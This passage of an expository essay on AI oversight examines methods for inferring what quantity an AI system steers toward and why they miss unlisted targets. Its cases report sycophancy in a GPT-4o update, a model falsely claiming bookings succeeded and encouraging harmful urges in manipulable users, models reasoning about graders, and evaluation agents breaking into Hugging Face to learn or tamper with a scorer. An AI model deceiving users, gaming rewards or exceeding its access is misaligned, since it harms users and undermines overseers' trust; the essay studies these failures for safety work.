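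The extra feature also improves the forecast. The average log-probability of the robot's choices rises from −0.56 to −0.44, so an overseer who judges features by how well they predict will keep this one. If the operator later moves the antennas so that the back streets have the signal nine times out of ten, the average falls to −0.99, worse than the −0.69 of a coin flip. Before the move, the overseer cannot tell from the fit whether the robot prefers the feature itself or something correlated with it.

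*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that inference is difficult when the known features do not capture the preferences behind the behaviour, and defines an extended task in which the learner must find the missing features as well as the reward. Such a learner could recover an omitted combination, because a learned feature can be any formula over the recorded state, but it could not recover the signal in the example, which is not part of that state.

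Another source of error is the assumed link between reward and behaviour. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of this link are wrong in most applications, but there has been little research on the consequences. The paper examines exactly when each model tolerates such errors. It cites earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on observers who are mistaken about which options the system had. For example, if the shorter route was closed, taking the longer one is no evidence of a preference for it. Correcting these errors is useful, but even a perfect model of how the robot chooses would not supply the missing signal.

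Experiments can help more than passive observation. Arghal and colleagues point out that an observer who designs the environments can in principle identify a system's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the system maximizes its reward perfectly and that the environment is fully observable. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The second assumption also fails whenever the overseer does not measure the quantity the system is steering.

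### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is a reward to find. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a goal explains behaviour better than a simple mechanism does. Attributing to a falling stone the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do.

Their method takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and calculates how probable the outputs are under two broad models. The device model M_d averages over many rules that map inputs directly to outputs. The agent model M_g averages over a set of goals, and for each goal assumes that the system takes a best action except for some unknown rate of error. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

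$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent model had four goals, one for each balloon. The device model chose each move from the previous move and the type of square in front. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path in nats, so a lower number means the model explains the path better.

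| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| The same path, if the agent model does not allow a change of goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
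| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The two rows for the path that changes direction show what happens when a goal is not on the method's list. The agent model wins easily if it allows a change of goal, but if it allows only a single fixed goal, the device model wins for the same behaviour by 27.7 nats, or odds of about a trillion to one. A very confident verdict of "device" may therefore mean only that the list lacked the right kind of goal.

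The formula has this weakness because it assumes that one of the two models is right. On the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing uniformly among four moves would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either model. An overseer who reads only the percentage would not learn that both explanations had failed. Reporting the two scores next to a simple baseline would reveal the failure with no extra work.

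It would still miss some unlisted targets. If the triangle travelled down a straight corridor to an unmarked square, the device model would predict most of the triangle's moves from the rule "keep going", and the scores would look normal. An unlisted target would show up in the scores only if the route to it were complicated enough for both models to predict it badly.

Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that considers every computable reward function and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It would need no list of goals, but it is impractical to compute. It would also still miss any target that leaves no trace in the history of recorded inputs and outputs, because each reward function takes that history as its input.

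### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection to judging a system only by what it does. A rock might happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world.

Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this, the mouse starts choosing left.

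The method gives every variable a *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy, and the mechanism of its position is how slippery the ice is. The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

1. Change one mechanism while holding all the others fixed except one, and check whether that one responds. If it does, draw an arrow to it from the mechanism that changed.
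2. Cut the variable at the start of the arrow off from its own effects. If the response stops, the variable mattered only as a means to something else. The mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position has no bearing on whether it gets the cheese.
3. Cut the responding variable off from its effects. If it still responds, it was not responding for the sake of its consequences.
4. Treat every arrow that survives step 2 and disappears in step 3 as running from a goal to a decision.

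Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct diagram if, among other things, the agents always choose optimally and the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable. These conditions are hard to meet outside a software simulation. The method can find a decision under weaker conditions, with some risk of false positives, but the model must still contain either the goal or a variable on the causal path from the decision to the goal.

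This condition fails in some simple cases. Suppose the floor is dry, so the mouse always ends up where it chose to go, and a bell rings if it goes right. The experimenter records the choice, the cheese and the bell. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy and moving the bell does not, so the method correctly identifies the cheese as the goal and the bell as a side effect. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the only experiment left is to move the bell, and the mouse keeps going right. The method then draws no arrows and finds no agent, and it would return the same diagram for a clockwork mouse that can only turn right.

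On the icy floor, leaving the cheese out of the model has a different result, because the mouse's position lies between its choice and the cheese. The mouse still adapts if the ice starts to carry it the wrong way. Since the model contains nothing further along the path, the position passes step 2, and the method correctly identifies the mouse as an agent but incorrectly identifies its goal as being on the right. A confounded experiment can cause the same error. If the bell hangs from the cheese dish, every experiment that moves the bell also moves the cheese, so the bell will look like the goal.

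The result also depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, they generally count the process that trains a reinforcement learning policy but not the finished policy. The latch from the three-switch example would also fail this test. It steers switch C, but it would keep pushing the same way even if someone rewired the switch so that this push turned C off. An overseer who wants to detect steering therefore can't rely on this definition without either retraining the system for each experiment or informing it of the change. Informing it may be possible for a language model, since the prompt can describe the change.

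MacDermott and colleagues add that the theory does not settle what counts as a mechanism. They point out that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

### An agent made of parts with other goals

The overseer also has to decide which parts to treat as one system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) studies groups that pursue a goal none of their members has. Its first example is the *actor-critic* design, a common kind of reinforcement learning system with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its payoff is higher the closer its prediction is to the actual reward. The actor chooses the action, and its payoff is the critic's prediction, so neither part's payoff is the reward itself.

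Suppose the environment has two states, which give a reward with probabilities of 20% and 90%. Action 0 leads to the better state 30% of the time and action 1 leads to it 80% of the time. An accurate critic predicts a reward of

- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for action 0
- 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 for action 1

so the actor takes action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. The whole system follows the reward wherever it goes. Yet a standard graphical test for incentives, applied to each part separately, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state.

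Kenton and colleagues had already proposed viewing the pair as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues supply the argument, using *causal abstraction*. A coarse model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one if making a change in the detailed model and then translating the outcome into the coarse variables always gives the same result as translating the change first and then making it in the coarse model. They prove that a model containing only the action, the state and the reward meets this condition, and that its action is always the best response to the reward.

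In this example, the overseer's list of variables is complete and includes the reward. The overseer could test both parts against the reward, correctly find that neither has it as a payoff, and still fail to identify the whole system's target. A complete list of variables is therefore not enough if the overseer attributes the actions to the wrong units.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, which rules out an agent at the coarse level. Since a constant payoff fits any behaviour, they call an agent *non-trivial* only if the way it responds to its direct causes changes in some circumstances. Their Proposition 16 states that a coarse variable is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

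- Every setting of the coarse mechanisms corresponds to some possible change in the detailed model.
- The translation loses no information about the direct causes of the coarse variable.
- The detailed parts that make up the variable have independent mechanisms, meaning that each part keeps the same rule whatever happens to the mechanisms of the others.

The proof compares any two circumstances at the coarse level. The first condition ensures that each results from some change in the detailed model. The parts keep their rules, so they respond to their causes in the same way in both circumstances. The translation loses nothing about those causes, so the coarse variable also responds the same way in both and is therefore not a non-trivial agent.

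The second condition matters because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look adaptive. For example, suppose a lamp turns on when a traffic signal is red and off when it is green, but an observer records only that the signal is lit. If the share of time the signal is red rises from 20% to 80%, so does the share of time the lamp is on. The recorded cause is the same throughout, so the lamp seems to have changed its policy.

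Proposition 16 could help an overseer because it does not require a list of possible goals. If no part ever changes its rule, no grouping that meets the other two conditions will reveal an agent. But the overseer has to check for rule changes against the mechanisms in its model. A part that adapts only to something outside the model would look independent, and the overseer could wrongly clear the group.

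Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well the approach works when an abstraction is only approximate. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens who vote on pollution levels. They then reduced individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax might, and checked whether a model that treats each country as one agent could predict the new levels. They assumed a quadratic utility function for each country and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries.

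| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote decides | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The model works well for the first two rules but fails for the third, where it does worse than the baseline. The network may have failed to learn the translation, which is how Jørgensen and colleagues describe the result, or the countries may not behave like agents under random dictatorship.

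### Trained classifiers and their labels

All of these methods need candidates for the goal or for the variables it depends on. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to score goal-directedness without naming a goal. They generate some policies at random and others by maximizing randomly generated reward functions, then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. A policy's score is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the policy was generated from a reward function, so a probability of 90% gives a score of 9.

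They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, and described each policy by properties they worked out by hand. The most predictive property was whether the policy stays in the same state forever, followed by how many other states it could reach from the states it visits, and then how long it takes to enter a loop. This makes sense because a policy that seeks reward will often travel to a good region before it settles. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, and combining the properties raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04.

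People still choose the properties and the rewards used for training. Each reward depends on environment states that the designer defined. If a policy pursues something outside those states, the classifier may treat its moves as random and give it a low score. The score doesn't specify a goal, so the overseer has nothing to compare with the behaviour.

Tests in a larger environment, a simulated taxi, suggest that such a classifier can learn to detect behavior that often accompanies goal pursuit rather than goal pursuit itself. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to deliver passengers and, wherever a policy stayed put, replaced that action half of the time with one that moved. This change doesn't give a policy a new goal, but the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, which surprised Xu and Rivera. They call the taxi results inconclusive.

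Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned one version on mathematics problems with a training signal from every token, and others with a signal from one or ten randomly chosen tokens, as a rough analogue of rewards that depend on only a few states. A classifier that read the models' internal activity ranked them in the expected order, even after fine-tuning on a different set of problems. But a signal from one token is very different from a goal, and the classifier may have detected how much training signal a model received. Xu and Rivera raised a similar concern about their taxi experiments, where a classifier could measure how much training a policy had received.

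Arghal and colleagues read more specific content from internal activity. Their *probe* is a small classifier that takes GPT-OSS-20B's activity and the coordinates of a square, and labels the square as agent, goal, wall, open, or padding, which fills out the smaller grids. A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The hidden-layer probe tended to mark several squares around the true goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids.

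They then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map, and on average across grid sizes, 82.5% did. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many of them came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The share of explained moves rose further when they counted any move that suited at least one of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. Some of that rise is automatic, because a longer list of candidates will fit more moves whatever the system is doing.

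People chose the five labels and included none for keys, although keys attracted the same model in other grids. The probe divides its probability among these labels, with no option for "none of these", so it would have to classify a key's square as "open", "goal" or something else on the list. Adding a label for keys is simple once somebody suspects them, but it doesn't help detect a target nobody has thought of. Methods that search internal activity without labels avoid this restriction.

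Even when a label is correct, the model may not use the information. Arghal and colleagues replaced internal activity to make the model act as if the agent or the goal were elsewhere. Its choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once. Changing a single layer at the positions the probe read had no effect. They describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the information affects the model's choices.

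### Which failures an overseer could notice

The table compares what each method returns when the true target is missing, and what might alert the overseer.

| Method | What a person chooses | Typical result without the target | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Features of each option | Noise, or weight on a correlated feature | A high error rate, or forecasts that fail in new conditions |
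| Agent-or-device comparison | Goals, and the inputs a device responds to | "Device" | Both models predict badly |
| Changing the consequences | Variables and experiments | No agent, or a substitute goal | The policy changes when no recorded mechanism has |
| Causal abstraction | Detailed variables, grouping and translation | Only the goals of the parts | The model of the group predicts badly |
| Policy classifier | Training policies and their measured properties | A low score | None in the score itself |
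| Labelled probe | Labels | One of the listed labels | Moves that the decoded map does not explain |

The policy classifier and the method based on changing consequences give the least sign that they have failed. Good experimental practice makes this worse for the second method. An experimenter who holds everything else fixed while moving the bell also holds the cheese fixed, which removes the variation that would have exposed the mouse. A sloppier experiment in which the cheese sometimes moved would at least produce policy changes that no variable in the model could explain.

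Inverse reinforcement learning is more informative here, if the overseer does not accept "noise" as an explanation. The delivery robot seems to make errors on a quarter of its trips. If the overseer could repeat one of those trips under identical conditions, a robot that erred at random would sometimes take the other route, but this one would make the same "error" every time. The overseer would then know that the choice depends on something outside the record, though not that it is the wireless signal. A feature correlated with the signal makes this dependence harder to detect because it accounts for part of the apparent noise. The better the feature predicts the robot's choices, the less reason the overseer has to repeat a trip.

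## How an AI system comes to steer a quantity nobody listed

The delivery robot example assumed that the robot sought a wireless signal. Developers do not deliberately give a system an unlisted target, except in test models where researchers plant one. Such a target can come from a gap in the objective the developers wrote, from something they rewarded without noticing, from the system's influence on its users, or from the demands of a long task.

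### Objectives that leave something out

An objective usually covers only part of what its designers care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimizing such an objective does harm. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a person's utility rises with every attribute. The person gives a robot a *proxy*, a utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute. The robot then changes the world gradually, along any path of possible states, to make the proxy as high as possible.

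Their Theorem 1 states that if the path settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could then lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the path could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The following numbers come from a new calculation that uses these formulas, sets a minimum of 0 for each attribute, and begins from an invented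 starting point.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility improves at first, so a short trial of this recommender would give a misleadingly good result.

Theorem 2 concerns how bad the outcome can get. It requires *compactness*, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any utility level chosen in advance. Under this condition, utility ends up at or below the chosen level, however low, if some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

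In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because an attribute's minimum may not be low enough to make the overall outcome worse. In one of his examples, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 even though the robot drives one of the two attributes to zero. He also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He instead proposes *Actual Balance*: some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The recommender above meets this condition. With diversity at 0, its highest possible utility is 17.3, which is less than the initial 18. Neth's condition seems easier to judge in real cases, but like the original theorems, it describes only the long run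 and doesn't show how soon the harm will occur.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value. The other is to keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, which works if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that people would then need to measure attributes that the designers left out because they were hard to measure.

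The loss of diversity starts as a side effect. The proxy does not depend on diversity, so if the company put varied posts on a separate page that took nothing from the main feed, removing them would not raise the proxy. The side effect becomes steering once restoring diversity lowers the proxy. If editors put varied posts into slots that more profitable ones could fill, a recommender that is still optimizing will replace them, and diversity will fall back to its minimum however often the editors raise it. In the model, all attributes share one budget, so steering begins as soon as the budget runs out. An overseer who logged only revenue and engagement would see both dip and then recover, with no record that the recommender had pushed diversity back down.

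### Rewarding something that goes along with good answers

Training can also reward a quantity that nobody considered, because it tends to accompany what the developers did want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

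The update had gone through several checks before release.

| Check | What it tracked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
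| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Sycophancy is therefore a very clear case of a quantity that the overseer could name but did not measure.

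The user trial was also flawed because thumbs ratings were both part of the training reward and one of the trial's measures of success. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would therefore tend to do well in the trial. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers were not limited to those measures, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive response and released the update.

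OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model early. People who use the model might notice missing quantities other than the one the sycophancy tests cover.

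According to OpenAI, the new system prompt mitigated much of the harm. This suggests that the finished model, unlike a thermostat, did not strongly counteract the change. But if someone made the model less agreeable and then trained it further with the same rewards, the training would probably make it agreeable again. An overseer who tests only the finished model could wrongly conclude that nothing is steering toward agreement, which is why Kenton and colleagues' distinction between a training process and the policy it produces matters here.

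Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured a similar effect at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart. They then used its predictions, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a chat model, and tested those versions on live users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
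|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. The reward model was accurate, in that its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chat model. But a reward model that predicts hearts accurately can still reward anything correlated with them.

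Han and colleagues checked one unwanted correlate, response length, because training often changes it in unexpected ways, and found that it shifted by at most 2%. They discovered the goodbyes by comparing the versions' responses by hand, and they warn that this kind of inspection does not scale. The repeated goodbyes could be a fixed habit, or the model could be trying to end each conversation. The published examples fit both explanations, so an experimenter would have to vary how effectively a goodbye ends the conversation to tell them apart.

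OpenAI later traced a much odder trait to a reward used in training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI first looked into this because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked that the check include them.

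OpenAI found the explanation several months later. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward intended only to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words.

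OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's own outputs became training data, so the model learned to imitate its earlier mentions of goblins. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. When a trait outlasts its original reward, copied training data explains this as well as the idea that the model defends the trait. OpenAI reported no evidence that a model brought goblins back after they were suppressed within a conversation.

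### Systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender can get better at predicting what people will click by learning more about their tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in the data through its own predictions or behaviour. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the system does not yet act on it, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training setup can lead the system to start acting on it.

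Suppose a user wants sport on half of all days and music on the other half, in an order the recommender cannot predict, and clicks only if the day's recommendation matches. Whatever the recommender shows, it gets clicks on 50% of days. If several months of nothing but sport shift the user's tastes so that they want sport on 90% of days, the recommender can keep showing sport and get clicks on 90% of days. Another recommender might reach 90% by learning to predict what the user wants each day, without changing their tastes. The two would look identical on a dashboard of click rates.

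The tests that exposed the latch also show that the sport recommender is steering the user's tastes. If a holiday revives the user's interest in music, more months of sport will weaken it again, whereas random recommendations would not. But learning only from the next click gives a recommender no incentive to start doing this, because sport and music do equally well on the first day and the gain appears only over many months. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues more generally that training over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy.

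The same paper proposes that designers estimate these shifts before release. They would use past interactions to train a model of how users' preferences change, simulate how users would respond to the new recommender, and compare the result with a range of "safe" shifts, which might include the changes that would happen without the recommender. The method worked in simulated experiments. In practice, its weak point is probably estimating how preferences would change without a recommender, since most users' histories already include the influence of one.

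Language-model assistants can influence users more directly because they can argue with them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises the concern that a personalized assistant could gradually shift a user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The passage argues for this possibility without experimental evidence.

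In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Some users, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave better ratings when the model encouraged the urge. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their urges, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

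This kind of targeting is hard to detect with averages. If 2% of users are gameable, an overseer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests may be even less likely to catch it, because their prompts may not contain the cues the model responds to. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, benchmark scores improved but the harmful behaviour in this setting fell very little.

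Another of their settings comes closest to showing a defence against disturbance. Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see this. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted an error, so it learned to avoid admitting errors, mainly by claiming that the booking had succeeded, but also by casting doubt on whether the user should book at all. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but training shifted the model towards getting good ratings by talking users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether the weather made the trip worthwhile.

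In the booking setting, the model pursued good ratings both with and without the filter, and the overseer measured those ratings. The unlisted quantity was users' desire to book. Lowering it already helped the model before the filter was added, and the model turned to this method once the filter blocked its lies. A check for false statements would have suggested that the filter had solved the problem. The method changed between separate training runs, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished model would switch methods by itself. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on how realistic the simulated users are, but argue that the risk remains as long as a small minority of real users give similar feedback.

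### Intermediate aims on long tasks

A system that works on a task for hours or days has to achieve many things the task description never mentions, such as getting access to a file or finding out why a test failed. An evaluation usually records only whether the task succeeded. If some intermediate condition helps with many tasks, training on success will also reward actions that produce it. The system may then restore that condition whenever it is lost. This counts as steering even if the system would stop maintaining the condition once it was no longer useful.

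In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the evaluation organization METR and the research group Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

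An evaluation that records only successes does not measure what agents know about the scorer, even though this knowledge is easy to name and researchers have long worried about systems that manipulate their own scores. The finding also rests on the reasons that agents wrote down, which can be misleading. Williams and colleagues found that training distorted the model's written reasoning, which almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Kenton and colleagues' test for intermediate goals suggests a more direct check, in which researchers could make the score irrelevant to the agents and see whether they still try to learn how the scorer works.

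OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that, during some training aimed at improving capabilities, o3 and newer OpenAI models began to reason more about how their environment rewarded or graded them. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Such reasoning is a plausible precursor to trying to influence the grader.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI found the failures during limited internal use and paused access while it built new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. Here again, the overseer extended its list of what to measure after the failures had occurred.

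### Would a longer list have been enough?

A sceptic could accept all of these cases and still think the problem is just an incomplete checklist. Excessive agreement, goodbyes, goblins, narrower tastes and knowledge of a scorer are all easy to describe in ordinary words, and developers could measure each one once they had thought of it. In most cases, the published evidence does not show that the finished system counteracted disturbances to the quantity. On this view, these cases are a reason to measure more things, and targets beyond human vocabulary remain speculation.

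The sceptic is right that developers could have named the quantities they missed in the known cases. But these cases are a biased sample, because a developer can report a case only after somebody has noticed and described it. A quantity that is hard to describe briefly would be much less likely to appear in a published account. It might show up only as a vague impression, like the testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off, though that problem turned out to have a familiar name, sycophancy. The known cases therefore provide very little evidence about how often systems steer quantities that nobody could name.

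Even for quantities that can be described, a longer list helps only if someone can guess what to put on it. Sycophancy was an obvious candidate, and OpenAI could have tested for it before release. A reviewer could also have easily counted mentions of goblins, but had no reason to pick that word over thousands of others. Goblin mentions are an omitted combination, because OpenAI had the text of the responses but lacked the right formula to apply to it. An automated comparison of word frequencies between model versions could have flagged the word without anyone suspecting it. The same comparison would not reveal whether months of recommendations had narrowed a user's tastes, because that requires evidence about what the user would have wanted otherwise.

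## When the overseer has no concept for the steered quantity

A word count could have caught the goblins because "goblin" is a word. A target that no short phrase describes would be harder to find. It would still be a physical quantity, and therefore some function of the world's detailed state. An overseer can fail to find it for two reasons.

An overseer may fail to measure a quantity because its instruments are too coarse. Suppose a program steers the timing of its messages to within a few millionths of a second, but the log records only whole seconds. The overseer knows what timing is and could install a better clock, so this is an ordinary omitted variable.

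The other reason is that the overseer has no short definition of the quantity, even though the record contains enough information to determine it. For example, the million pixel values in a photograph may be enough to determine whether it shows a cat, but nobody has written a short formula for "cat" in terms of pixels. Someone who could reason only about pixels would have all the data and still lack the concept. An AI system might use internal quantities that are as hard to express in human vocabulary as "cat" is in pixels.

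Most quantities have no short definition. Twenty on-off switches have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A yes-or-no quantity assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 such quantities. But there are fewer than 2^1,001 definitions of up to 1,000 bits, so almost every quantity needs a far longer one. Most of these quantities are arbitrary lists of answers, and a system could steer one only by storing the list. The quantities that matter to an overseer have short definitions in the system's own vocabulary but long ones in every vocabulary the overseer uses.

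The theorem about program lengths limits the difference between those two lengths to the length of a program that translates one vocabulary into the other. If the system's vocabulary is the internal activity of a network with billions of weights, that program may be almost as large as the network, so the theorem offers little practical help.

### Carrying a human goal into a machine's model

Most work on mismatched concepts starts from a concept that people already have. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding where that concept lies in a machine's model of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates it with a program meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example avoids having to describe complex human values, since diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the definition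 helps only if the program can tell what in its model counts as a carbon atom. If the developers wrote the goal for a model in which atoms were basic objects, and the program then learned nuclear physics, its new model might not include carbon as a basic object.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of event an *ontological crisis*. A system's utility function assigns values to the states of its model, so if the system replaces the model, the function may no longer be well defined. The paper's example is a system that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. If the goal refers to the movement of atoms and the system switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it needs a new way to evaluate states.

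De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function U and building a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. The value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), or the average of U if φ gives probabilities over several old states. He chooses φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect without translation. A state and its translation should also predict the same sensor readings.

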